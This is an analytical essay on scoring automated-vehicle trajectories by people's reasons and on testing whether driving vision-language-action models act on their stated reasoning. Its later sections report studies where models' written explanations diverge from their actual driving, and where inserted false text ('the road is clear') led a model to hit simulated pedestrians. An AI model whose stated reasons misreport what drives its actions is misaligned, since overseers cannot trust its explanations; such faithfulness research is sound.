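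Kozlovski breaks the tracking condition into three tasks: identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them, and choosing an action on that basis. The formula's designers identify the reasons, and the formula weighs them only by applying weights somebody has already chosen. Calvert describes an earlier score that covers the other half of meaningful human control by rating how far each person involved can control the vehicle.

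Averaging over time is also a moral choice. If the car almost touches the cyclist for one second of a 20-second trajectory, that second can lower the cyclist's average score by at most 0.05. Geisslinger and colleagues' risk planner uses the worst moment instead of an average. In his dissertation, Suryana says averaging is one of several options and acknowledges that the choice may depend on normative assumptions.

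### What satisfies the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist

The three people have the same concerns as before, with the driver in the passenger's place. Let $x$ be the number of metres the car is over the centre line and $d$ its distance from the cyclist in metres. Let $t_D$ and $t_C$ be the total number of seconds it has spent too close to him by the driver's and the cyclist's standards. Once the limits are passed, the scores are

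$$f_{policymaker}=e^{-0.2x}\qquad f_{driver}=e^{-0.2(t_D-10)}\qquad f_{cyclist}=e^{-0.2(8-d)}\cdot e^{-0.2(t_C-5)}$$

The policymaker's score is 1 while the car is on its own side. The driver's is 1 when the car is more than 12 m from the cyclist or has spent less than 10 seconds within that distance. The cyclist's first and second factors are both 1 when the car is more than 8 m away, and the second also stays at 1 until the car has spent 5 seconds closer than that. The four distance and time limits come from Suryana and colleagues' companion study of a supervisor, which used the same kind of functions.

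Some evidence supports the general shape. Suryana and colleagues cite a field test in which cyclists changed how they rode, for instance by speeding up, when a car followed them for a long time. They also cite research that links waiting and time pressure to impatience. The evidence for the rates of decline is much weaker. For the exponential form, they cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones, which is weak evidence for how annoyance grows with metres or seconds. The constant 0.2 is a setting engineers can adjust.

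Using 0.2 everywhere makes a metre and a second count the same, which nobody argued for. A car 3.5 m over the line still scores 0.50 with the policymaker, while a driver who has waited 20 seconds past her limit scores 0.02.

The driver's function also wrongly measures the time spent near the cyclist instead of the delay. A car that stayed 13 m back and drove at 5 km/h for an hour would get a perfect score of 1 for all three people, although the driver would have missed her meeting. None of the candidates behaves like this, so the problem doesn't show up in the results, but a planner that searched for the highest score would presumably find such a trajectory.

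Conversely, no overtaking car can satisfy the cyclist's function. The simulated road is 7 m wide, so a car passing him is always closer than the 8 m limit. That limit may suit a car behind him, but it is far too large for one beside him.

### Four trajectories with equal weights

Suryana and colleagues adapted an existing planner to produce the four candidates, and describe whom each one favours:

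| Trajectory | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Small-gap overtake | The driver, with limited concern for the cyclist and policymaker |
| Medium-gap overtake | The driver and cyclist, with moderate concern for the policymaker |
| Large-gap overtake | The cyclist and driver, with the least concern for the policymaker |
| Following | The policymaker, while neglecting the driver and cyclist |

When all three people are weighted equally, the small-gap overtake scores highest and following scores lowest. This is strange, since the small-gap overtake was meant to put the driver first.

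The conversion rate between metres and seconds largely explains why following comes last. The policymaker gives close following a 1, but the other two scores fall towards 0 the longer it lasts, so the total approaches $(1+0+0)/3\approx 0.33$. A pass lowers the policymaker's score much less than this, and only for a few seconds. Once the car is back in its lane and well ahead, all three scores return to 1, and the total approaches 1 as the trajectory continues. Over a long enough stretch of road, any completed pass scores higher than close following.

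That doesn't explain why the small gap beats the large one, since both put an end to the waiting. The cyclist's 8 m limit is probably the main reason. Suppose the car has followed him closely for 12 seconds and then passes, either 1 m from him and 1 m over the line, or 2 m from him and 2 m over the line. At the moment when the car is alongside, the scores are:

| | 1 m gap | 2 m gap | Difference |
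| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policymaker | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| Cyclist | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.01 |

Doubling the gap lowers the policymaker's score by about 11 times as much as it raises the cyclist's. The cyclist's score is already so low, because of the 8 m limit and the long wait, that another metre hardly changes it. A real cyclist would notice that metre a great deal. If his score depended only on the sideways gap, stayed at 1 from 2 m upwards, and decayed exponentially at a rate of 2 per metre below that, it would be 0.14 for the narrow pass and 1 for the wide pass. The wide pass would then easily come out ahead in this comparison.

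The exact totals also depend on how long each pass lasts and how far the car goes over the line, so this calculation explains the direction of the result but not its size. It still shows that the ranking reflects the chosen functions more than what people want from the car.

Suryana and colleagues say that their framework only reveals the tension between the traffic rule and people's other concerns, without endorsing breaking the rule. They compare the pass to a driver mounting the kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. In his dissertation, Suryana likewise says that picking the highest-scoring trajectory is only for evaluation and comparison. But in the vehicle architecture he proposes there, the planner sends the highest-scoring trajectory to the controller, so the score determines whether the car crosses the line.

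### Changing the weights

Suryana and colleagues then repeat the comparison for many combinations of weights. The small-gap overtake ranks first when the driver has most of the weight, the large-gap overtake when the cyclist does, and following when the policymaker does.

Equal weights fit poorly with the expert interviews, in which most experts put the cyclist first and none put the passenger first. Suryana acknowledges that nobody has yet built these priorities into the scoring. Doing so would probably favour the large gap, because more weight on the cyclist shifts the scoring towards it.

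*A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, concludes that everyday ethical decisions are "highly sensitive to the weights". Small changes in the weights can switch the car from one trajectory to another, but with only four candidates, the choice has to switch abruptly at some point. Leaving the balance factor aside, each trajectory's total score changes linearly with the weights, so the possible weights divide into regions with straight borders, each with a different best-scoring trajectory. Well inside a region, a small change in the weights doesn't affect the choice. At a border, two trajectories have the same score, so by the formula's standard it doesn't matter which one the car takes, though it may matter to the cyclist if the switch halves the gap the car leaves him.

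Suryana and colleagues do not name the medium-gap overtake among the winners, although it seems like the natural compromise. A weighted sum can rank a compromise below another option whatever the weights are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow pass scores 0.90 with the policymaker and 0.50 with the cyclist, a wide pass scores 0.50 and 0.90, and a medium pass scores 0.68 with both. With equal weights for these two people, the medium pass gets 0.68 and the others get 0.70. Moving weight towards either person raises the score of one of the extremes and leaves the medium pass at 0.68, so the medium pass never wins, even though it is the only option that scores above 0.50 with both people.

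### The balance function

Suryana and colleagues worry that a designer could give somebody a weight of zero, which would mean that the car no longer tracked that person's reasons at all. They add the balance function to discourage this:

$$B(w,w^*)=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(w_i-w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(w_i^*)^2}}\right)\cdot\min_i\frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

Here $w^*$ is the ideal set of weights, which are normally equal. The first factor shrinks as the actual weights move away from the ideal, and the second is zero if anyone's weight is zero. With equal weights, $B$ is 1.

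In the worked example, Suryana and colleagues report $B=0.487$ for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the printed formula gives about 0.40. The numerator of the fraction, the standard deviation of the weights, is 0.189 and the denominator is 0.577, so the first factor is $1-0.189/0.577=0.673$. This is multiplied by the smallest ratio, $0.2/0.333=0.6$. Omitting the denominator gives $(1-0.189)\times0.6=0.487$, so the software may have used a simpler formula than the printed one. The dissertation repeats both the formula and the reported value.

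The mistake doesn't affect which trajectory is chosen, because $B$ depends only on the weights. For any given weights, it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants strict compliance with the law may have to update the balance function as well as the weights, but updating the balance function would rescale the scores without changing their order.

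The factor does matter when someone compares totals with a fixed threshold. No total can be higher than $B$, so with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, even a trajectory that satisfied everyone perfectly would score only 0.40. An engineer who required a total of at least 0.7 would reject every trajectory the car could take.

It also explains why Suryana and colleagues find that all the scores converge and no preference emerges when one person has zero weight, since the formula then multiplies everything by zero. This protection for the person left out is easy to get around. A designer who gives the cyclist a weight of 0.001 gets a complete ranking again, and it will be almost the same as if the cyclist didn't exist.

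Balanced weights don't guarantee a balanced result. With equal weights, scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 average to 0.7 and $B$ imposes no penalty, even though one of the three people has been treated badly.

### A supervisor that asks for a new trajectory

The companion study, published as *A Human Reasons-based Supervision Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), evaluates each person's score separately. It adds a supervisor to an ordinary planner and controller. The supervisor computes the three scores at every time step and triggers a search for a new path if the lowest is below 0.7. The planner can then temporarily lower the penalty for entering the forbidden lane.

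In the cyclist scenario without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. By then the driver's score had fallen almost to zero. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new search at 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the pass and then returned to 1. By the printed formula, the driver's score can't drop below 0.7 until 11.8 seconds, which is close to the reported 11.5 seconds.

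This shows that the supervisor works with a standard planner and controller without major changes to either, but it isn't evidence of better moral judgement. The car saved the 17 seconds by overtaking, and a timer that allowed it to cross the line after 11.5 seconds would have saved as much time. The supervisor's advantage over a timer is that it lets an engineer see whose score fell and when. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between people's reasons, and they leave the choice among alternatives to future work.

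They also warn that a lower threshold would delay the response, while a higher one would trigger too many searches. In this case the threshold matters less than the limits. The driver's score falls to 0.7 about 1.8 seconds after her patience runs out and to 0.5 after about 3.5 seconds. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 therefore delays the overtake by less than two seconds, whereas doubling her patience delays it by ten.

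The same threshold is much more lenient when applied to the policymaker's score, which drops below 0.7 only when the car is about 1.8 m over the line. The middle of an oncoming lane 3.5 m wide is 1.75 m from the line, so if the software measures from the middle of the car, the car could drive down the middle of that lane without the policymaker's score triggering the alarm. In practice, this supervisor responds to impatience and close following, but hardly at all to lawbreaking.

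One formula in the study is printed with its sign reversed, so it makes the cyclist's score for distance rise as the car gets closer, reaching 3.3 at 2 m on a scale that is supposed to end at 1. The dissertation repeats the error in its chapter on the supervisor but prints the correct version in its chapter on scoring trajectories. It is probably a misprint, since the cyclist's score did fall in the simulation when the car came close.

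Suryana and colleagues first state the planning problem with the thresholds as constraints, requiring every person's score to stay at or above 0.7. The simulated supervisor uses the thresholds only as a trigger, which works better. As constraints, they would rule out every pass on a 7 m road, because the cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 m of him. They would also rule out following him closely for long. The car could only stay more than 12 m behind him, where the functions give everyone the maximum score.

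### Whether weights can express a moral theory

Suryana and colleagues interpret giving regulation a dominant weight as deontological and prioritizing safety and comfort as utilitarian, though the dissertation calls the latter only "consequentialist".

The problem with Suryana and colleagues' reading is that a weight records how much someone's reason counts, but not why. A deontologist may give the cyclist most of the weight out of a duty of care, and a utilitarian may give it to the policymaker because she distrusts cars that make exceptions. Their reading would class each of them under the other's theory.

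The weighted sum is a more serious obstacle for the deontologist, because a large enough gain for the driver and the cyclist can always make up for a small enough breach of the law. She might try to prevent this by giving the policymaker all the weight, but then the balance factor is zero and every trajectory scores zero. If she also removed the balance factor, following the cyclist would beat every pass that crosses the line, but it would tie with squeezing past inside the lane, because the formula would ignore everything except the law. Under lexical priority, the lower-ranked reasons would break that tie.

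A large weight can still mimic lexical priority when there is a fixed list of candidates. Let $L$ be the smallest amount by which crossing the line lowers the average legal score. The other two people can gain at most 1 each, so together they can add no more than $1-w_1$ to the total, where $w_1$ is the policymaker's weight. The lawful trajectory is sure to win if

$$w_1L>1-w_1,\quad\text{which means}\quad w_1>\frac{1}{1+L}$$

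Suppose the mildest crossing takes the car 1 m over the line for 4 seconds of a 20-second trajectory. The legal score drops by 0.18 for a fifth of the time, so $L$ is 0.036, and the policymaker needs more than 96.5% of the weight. If the same crossing is part of a 40-second trajectory, he needs more than 98.2%, because the offence is averaged over a longer period. If the planner also considers going 10 cm over the line for 4 of the 20 seconds, he needs more than 99.6%. No weight below 100% is enough for every possible candidate, and at 100% the balance factor reduces the scores to zero.

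With a weight of 97% and the rest divided equally, a car that never breaks the law would score highest. But the balance factor reduces every total to about 0.01 or less, so even that car's score would look very poor.

Part of the difficulty is treating an offence as a matter of degree. Suryana and colleagues point out that law enforcement may regard compliance as all or nothing. If the legal score dropped to 0 whenever the car was over the line, 4 seconds out of 20 would lower the average by 0.2, and a weight above 83.3% would be enough. Engineers could also enforce the line as a constraint before scoring anything. That seems a more honest way to express an absolute prohibition, and it leaves the weights for conflicts where trade-offs are acceptable.

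The formula suits the utilitarian better because it adds up everyone's scores, but those scores don't measure welfare. The policymaker has a third of the influence, even though a car on the wrong side of an empty road does him no harm. The scores also leave out collision probability, so a much riskier pass scores the same as a safe one if the distances and times are the same.

The result also depends on who is on the list. If five more drivers are queuing behind the car and each counts as a separate person with an equal weight, saving time rises from one third of the total weight to three quarters, even though the balance factor stays at 1. A utilitarian would want to count those drivers, but would also need to know how much each of them loses by waiting, which a score for satisfied reasons doesn't measure.

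The formula seems best described as a way to give more or less influence to a lawmaker who thinks in terms of duties, or to a passenger who cares about outcomes. It trades their views off against each other whatever the weights are. Suryana and colleagues' weaker claim that the practical implications of moral theories can emerge from the scores is therefore easier to accept than the idea that a particular set of weights is deontological or utilitarian.

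### What an inspector could use it for

The framework is more convincing as a way to display trade-offs than to settle them. If a car takes a trajectory that scores low with the policymaker and high with the cyclist, anyone can see that the choice put the cyclist's reasons ahead of the policymaker's. Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could use the scores when approving new types of vehicle, without needing the manufacturer's source code. An inspector could check whether the chosen trajectories fit the manufacturer's declared priorities, or infer the weights that might explain the choices.

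For this purpose the three separate scores are more useful than the total, because they don't depend on the weights or the balance factor. They do depend on the functions, so the inspector would need to control those. Otherwise a manufacturer could make a minute of close following look perfectly satisfactory to the driver by setting her patience at 60 seconds instead of 10, and readers couldn't tell from the published score.

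Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a simplification, and they leave open how to set better ones and whether weights should change with the situation. They also assume that the functions correctly represent people's reasons, and call for studies of whether people feel that a car is responding to them. Such studies could start with the cyclist's function, by having cars pass volunteers at different distances and asking how each pass felt. Their test involved one car and one cyclist with no oncoming traffic, so it doesn't show how the scoring would work in dense traffic or with road users who have to negotiate with one another.

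They expect the framework to work with learned end-to-end planners as well as conventional ones, since it needs only the trajectories and the positions of the other road users. If a learned model produces only one trajectory, though, an inspector can score it but can't tell whether a better one was available unless someone else generates alternatives to rank it against.

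## Testing whether a learned driving model responds to reasons

A learned driving model usually has no line-crossing penalty that an inspector can read, and no separate intention to pass a cyclist. Many recent models, called vision-language-action models, seem to make up for this by giving reasons in text. They extend a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, so that it also outputs a trajectory. When the car is behind the cyclist, such a model might output text saying that the car is waiting because of the solid line, and then a trajectory that keeps the car behind the cyclist.

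The stated reason is the one in the model's text, and the operative reason is whatever the trajectory depends on. The two can differ even when the text and the motion agree. For example, a model that stays behind anything slow may also have learned that people mention solid lines in such scenes, so its explanation fits its driving by accident. The tracking condition concerns operative reasons, so testing it means changing a reason and seeing whether the driving changes.

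### A model that states its reason first

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind from NVIDIA. The model takes two seconds of video and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then outputs a trajectory for about the next six seconds. The part of the network that computes the trajectory can draw on the images as well as the explanation, so it could in principle compute the trajectory without using the explanation.

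The training data included 700,000 video segments with explanations. Each explanation names a decision from a fixed list, such as following a slower vehicle or briefly crossing a lane line to pass a blockage, and what in the scene led to it. Human labellers first marked possible causes using only the two seconds before the decision. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote an explanation to match. Language models produced most of the labels by a similar procedure. Suryana and colleagues object that such explanations rationalise a decision already made, so a model can learn to imitate them without connecting reasons to decisions.

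The human labellers also discarded clips of illegal or unsafe driving. They would presumably have discarded a clip of a driver crossing a double solid line to pass a cyclist, which leaves the model with few examples of careful drivers breaking a traffic rule for a good reason.

To measure agreement, software converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the explanation, and compares the two by fixed rules. The score is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA's researchers then trained the model further by rewarding outputs that scored well:

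| What the extra training rewarded | Quality of explanation (0–5) | Agreement with motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Quality of explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |

The middle row is the most instructive because it shows that rewarding good explanations produced better explanations that had less to do with the driving. The score of 0.85 is harder to interpret because training apparently rewarded the model according to the same matching rules used to calculate it.

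This kind of agreement is also weak evidence that the model responds to reasons. The rules cover only what the car is going to do, not why, so "slow down for the cyclist" and "slow down for the solid line" get the same score. A model could get a perfect score by describing a motion it was going to make anyway.

### Adding 13 reasons to the prompt

CARE-Drive tests whether a model's decisions depend on reasons, rather than testing for agreement. Suryana and colleagues used three general-purpose models from OpenAI: GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They told each model that it was the decision-making component of an automated vehicle and gave it a simulated view from the driver's seat and written facts such as the speeds and the lane width. The model had to choose whether to overtake the cyclist or stay behind.

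Some prompts also contained the 13 categories of reasons from the expert interviews, written as a policy. Avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model was to weigh legality, comfort, efficiency and the rest against one another. Suryana and colleagues requested the decision directly in some prompts, instructed the model to think step by step in others, and in others had it work through both options as separate branches. They ran every version 30 times because these models can answer the same prompt differently each time.

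In the basic situation the opposite lane was empty and the car had been following for 24 seconds. Without the reasons, all three models stayed behind in every run, however the prompt asked for the decision. With the reasons, they overtook this often:

| Prompt with the 13 reasons | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct decision | 20 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
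| Step by step | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Two branches | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

This effect is large and appears in eight of the nine combinations. In their discussion, Suryana and colleagues say they don't claim the reasons caused the decisions. That seems too modest for the added text as a whole, since the decisions changed when they added it and kept everything else the same. It is less clear which part of the text was responsible.

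They next looked for the prompt that agreed best with the experts, whose recommendation they took to be overtaking. Only GPT-4.1 with the step-by-step or two-branch prompt had overtaken in all 30 runs, so they tried those two in three situations, with and without an instruction to keep the explanation to a few sentences. The figures are the share of runs in which the model overtook:

| Situation | Step by step, no limit | Step by step, short | Two branches, no limit | Two branches, short |
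| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 50% | 97% | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car | 30% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Car behind, no oncoming car | 17% | 10% | 40% | 3% |

They chose the two-branch prompt. One of their main reasons was that the model still overtook in 93% of runs with an oncoming car under that prompt, while the rate fell to 30% under the step-by-step prompt.

### Changing the situation

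In the second stage, the prompt and the image, which showed an oncoming car, stayed the same while the written facts changed. The most important fact was the time to collision, which ranged from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. This is the time the car would have before meeting the oncoming vehicle, counted from when the car is beside the cyclist in the opposite lane. The other facts were whether a car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and how long the car had been following the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds). With the limit on explanations switched on or off, there were 120 combinations, tested in 3,600 runs.

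Suryana and colleagues summarised the results with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability $p$ of overtaking:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.953 + 3.015\,T + 1.330\,B - 0.872\,U - 0.049\,F - 4.184\,L$$

$T$ is the time to collision and $F$ the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $B$, $U$ and $L$ are 1 if there is a car behind, a hurried passenger or a limit on the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The fraction on the left is the odds of overtaking, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number by which that factor multiplies the odds. With everything at 0, the predicted chance of overtaking is 12.4%, and each change by itself moves it as follows:

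| Change | Odds ratio | Predicted chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to collision rises from 1.7 to 8.5 s | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| A car waits behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following time rises from 12 to 24 s | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| The explanation must be short | 0.015 | 0.2% |

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the model responds to some human reasons, especially safety, but unevenly. The time to collision and the car behind affect the model in the same direction as they affect drivers in studies of human driving. The hurried passenger has the opposite effect from what they expected. The experts' guidelines would explain a model that ignored the passenger's hurry, but they don't make hurry a reason to stay behind.

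Following time had no effect on the model's decision, although the cyclist's growing unease was one of the experts' main reasons for overtaking. This is not necessarily a serious failure, because Suryana and colleagues put the start of that unease at 10 seconds and the shortest time they tested was 12. A model that treated unease as either present or absent would not be expected to change its decision over the times tested. Including a following time of 3 seconds would have made the result much more informative.

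### Whether the model was responding to reasons

The length of the explanation has the strongest influence in the regression, even though no cyclist, passenger or lawmaker has a stake in it. Asking for a few sentences divides the odds of overtaking by about 66, whereas increasing the time to collision across its full range multiplies them by only 20. At a time to collision of 8.5 seconds, the formula predicts a 74% chance of overtaking if the explanation can be any length and 4% if it must be brief.

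On the empty road, the same instruction raised overtaking from 77% to 97%, which multiplies the odds by about nine, so less thought doesn't simply produce more caution. The odds ratio of 0.015 describes only scenes with an oncoming car, because the second stage used no others. One could reply, and may well be right, that people also decide differently when they have no time to think, and that generating text is part of how a language model reaches a decision.

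With short explanations, the model behaved more sensibly in the first two situations. It nearly always overtook on an empty road and never did so when a car was coming. Only the short explanations were also quick enough to use, since an unlimited explanation took 17 to 20 seconds and a gap of 8.5 seconds would have closed by then. When Suryana and colleagues connected the model to a simulated car, they used short explanations, and it overtook on the empty road and waited for the oncoming car. This shows that the model's decisions can control a car, but the prompt was chosen partly because it led the model to overtake in front of oncoming cars when explanations were long.

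That choice of prompt is the weakest step in the study. The experts had said that the car could overtake only if the opposite lane was clear. Suryana and colleagues still used "overtake" as the experts' answer for the scene with an oncoming car, and counted 93% as close agreement. With the rejected step-by-step prompt, the model overtook less often when a car was coming (30% against 50%), as one would want. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the responsiveness they found may partly depend on how they selected the prompt.

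With the chosen prompt, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs with an oncoming car and 23 of 30 without one. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so it is weak evidence that the oncoming car made overtaking more likely. The safer conclusion is that an oncoming car should have made the model clearly more cautious and did not. The 8.5-second gap was generous, though, since Suryana and colleagues cite a study in which human drivers finished such overtakes with an average of 3.3 seconds to spare.

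The effect of the car behind is more puzzling. In the calibration it reduced overtaking from 77% to 40%, and with short explanations from 97% to 3%, which is far too large a drop to be chance. In the second stage it nearly quadrupled the odds of overtaking. Both effects could be real, because only the second stage had an oncoming car. But it is hard to think of a reason why a car behind should count against overtaking when the road ahead is empty and in favour of it when a car is approaching.

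The regression also gives each factor a single effect, which hides some patterns. At the two longer following times, overtaking levelled off as the gap to the oncoming car grew, and in some conditions it fell. Concern for safety wouldn't explain the fall, because a larger gap makes passing safer.

The role of the 13 reasons is also uncertain. The second stage always included them, so we can't tell from it whether they made the model sensitive to the gap or the car behind. Suryana and colleagues also never tested a subset of the reasons or a different order. The policy has the model weigh legality against comfort and efficiency, which makes the law less like a constraint and more like a factor to be weighed. That permission alone might account for most of the change, so a single sentence saying that the car may cross the line when it is safe might have had the same effect as all 13 reasons.

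Even the runs without reasons are ambiguous. Suryana and colleagues interpret them as strict obedience to the law, but they never showed the models a broken line, where overtaking would be legal. A model that stays behind every cyclist, whatever the road marking, would have produced the same result of 30 out of 30.

### Editing what a driving model writes

Suryana and colleagues left out the newer GPT-5.2 because of access and cost. None of the three models they used outputs a trajectory. Later studies have examined models that do, often by changing the explanation before the model computes its trajectory.

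Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber tested three such models in a simulator for *VLADriveBench* (2026). They first fed each model's own explanation back to it, to check that the editing procedure did not affect the driving, and found no change. The explanations of one model, ORION, matched its speed control 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the scene, but the meaning of the words had little effect on its driving. One explanation that made ORION brake shortened its predicted path over three seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 m. ORION's text and driving agree because both respond to the same images.

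Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, showed the reverse. Its text matched its speed less reliably but did influence its driving. On an empty road, an inserted explanation about a pedestrian made the car travel 14.9 m less in 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but still stopped every time for a stationary car that filled the lane.

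The model failed to track the facts, because a false sentence influenced it more than a visible pedestrian did. If a car reliably acts on its stated reasons, its safety depends on how accurate those reasons are. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit, because NVIDIA trained the model on real video and it probably perceives scenes less accurately in a simulator.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving and added a control for wording. They measured how far the trajectory moved when they paraphrased each explanation, and subtracted that from how far it moved when they changed the meaning. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moved its trajectory about 19% as far as blanking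 out the cameras did, while deleting the explanation made almost no difference.

They also compared stated and actual directions in unedited runs. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. Another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from a different set. The comparison may somewhat understate Alpamayo's consistency, because a car that nudges left around a lorry on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started.

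The newest models in these studies are no better at following their own reasoning. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models on unusual scenes such as accidents and road closures. The most consistent model did everything it had written in about half the scenes. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39% and Alpamayo 2 in 14%, even though Alpamayo 2 had the best trajectories of the ten. In four of the models, Wagner and colleagues also tried hiding the explanation from the part that computes the trajectory, or stopping the model from producing one. Driving quality changed very little.

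Wagner and colleagues also used a simple motion model to carry out each model's written actions directly. For eight of the ten models, this produced better driving than the model's own trajectory, so the explanation was better than the decision it was meant to explain. The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions, and their own trajectories drove better than their written actions.

These studies seem to disagree about whether Alpamayo 1.5 depends on its explanations, probably largely because removing an explanation is a different test from contradicting it. If an explanation only repeats what the cameras show, the model loses little without it, but a false explanation gives the model something new to act on. Manalu and colleagues found both effects in the same model, which required running both tests.

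Changing the scene itself avoids the problem of artificial text. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) call an object "active" if the car would have moved differently had the object been absent for the past two seconds, which is close to the tracking condition applied to objects. They asked 13 models which objects mattered and what would follow from changing them. The best model got 70.6% right, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered well were no better than the others at producing the right trajectory for the changed scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) painted hazards into camera images and found that every model scored poorly, including one that generated text saying it needed to slow down and then sped up.

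A developer can also check for such mismatches while the car is driving, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes. But *Commit2Drive* (2026) points out that training methods only encourage text and motion to agree, and that guarantees still come mostly from rule-based checks outside the learned model.

### A better test with the cyclist

The later studies have better controls than CARE-Drive, but they mostly concern physical hazards and manoeuvres. CARE-Drive is the only one of them that asks how a model handles a conflict between the law, a cyclist's comfort and a passenger's hurry. Its scene could be combined with their controls, and each change would then have a predicted result:

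| Change | Expected result if the model responds to reasons |
| --- | --- |
| The solid line becomes a broken one | It overtakes more often |
| The oncoming car is further away | It overtakes more often, or equally often |
| The car has only just reached the cyclist | It overtakes less often |
| The policy puts legality above comfort and efficiency | It stays behind |
| Different wording, same 13 reasons | No change |
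| Unrelated text of the same length replaces the reasons | It behaves as it did without them |
| The explanation must be short | Little or no change |

The last three rows matter as much as the others. If rewording the policy changes the decision as often as changing the line does, the test shows that the model is responding to the policy's wording rather than to the law.

Researchers would have to run every situation with and without the reasons, and choose the prompt using scenes outside the test. They would also have to ask experts about each situation separately, so that passing in front of an oncoming car isn't counted as agreement with advice about an empty road. Testing more roads would help more than repeating runs, because 30 answers about one picture mostly show how consistent the model is on that picture.

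Finally, the test should measure the trajectory as well as check for the word "overtake", which doesn't specify how wide a gap the car leaves beside the cyclist. If the prompt said that the cyclist was a nervous beginner, a model that responded to this reason would leave a wider gap, and a researcher could measure the difference in metres.

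## What behaviour and drivers' experience can reveal about the values behind it

When a car gives a nervous new driver a wider gap, this doesn't show whether its designers think they owe the driver that room or only expect it to prevent injuries. In most traffic, duty and welfare favour the same trajectory. Both are reasons to brake for a pedestrian, keep back from a lorry and stay behind a cyclist on a blind bend, so an inspector couldn't tell from watching such driving which of the two produced it.

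Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the problem precise. If $D$ is the hypothesis that the planner follows duties, $U$ the hypothesis that it is utilitarian, and $b$ the behaviour the inspector observes, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid b)}{P(U\mid b)}=\frac{P(b\mid D)}{P(b\mid U)}\cdot\frac{P(D)}{P(U)}$$

An inspector can learn more from a few scenes where the two planners would probably act differently than from any amount of driving where they would act the same. If both would certainly brake for a pedestrian, the first fraction on the right is 1, and seeing the vehicle brake a million times doesn't change the inspector's odds. But if a duty-based planner stays behind a cyclist at a solid line in 95% of scenes and a utilitarian one does so in 50%, one wait multiplies the odds by 1.9, and five waits in unrelated scenes multiply them by about 25.

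### Scenes that differ in one respect

Authorities often paint solid lines where overtaking is dangerous, so breaking the law and causing harm tend to go together on real roads. A test has to vary them separately. Suppose the car behind the cyclist can either follow him, with a delay of 40 seconds, or pass him using the opposite lane, with a delay of 3 seconds. A tester first replaces a broken line with a solid one while keeping the expected harm the same, then keeps the line the same and changes only the expected harm. For example, a lorry close behind the car makes following more dangerous, and a slippery surface makes passing more dangerous.

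The harms below are invented. The harm of following comes first and the harm of passing second. Planners that weigh harm against time treat one unit of harm as equal to 10 seconds.

| Scene | Legal constraint, then lowest sum | Law first, then harm, then delay | Harm first, then law, then delay | Weighted sum, crossing costs 100 s | Harm and delay only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken line (4, 2) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
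| Solid line (4, 2) | Follow | Follow | Pass | Follow | Pass |
| Solid line, dangerous to stay (12, 2) | Follow | Follow | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Broken line, riskier pass (4, 6) | Pass | Follow | Follow | Pass | Pass |
| Broken line, dangerous pass (4, 10) | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow |

No two columns are the same, but the top and bottom rows don't help tell them apart. They are still useful as checks, because a car that follows every cyclist fails the top row and a car that overtakes every cyclist fails the bottom one.

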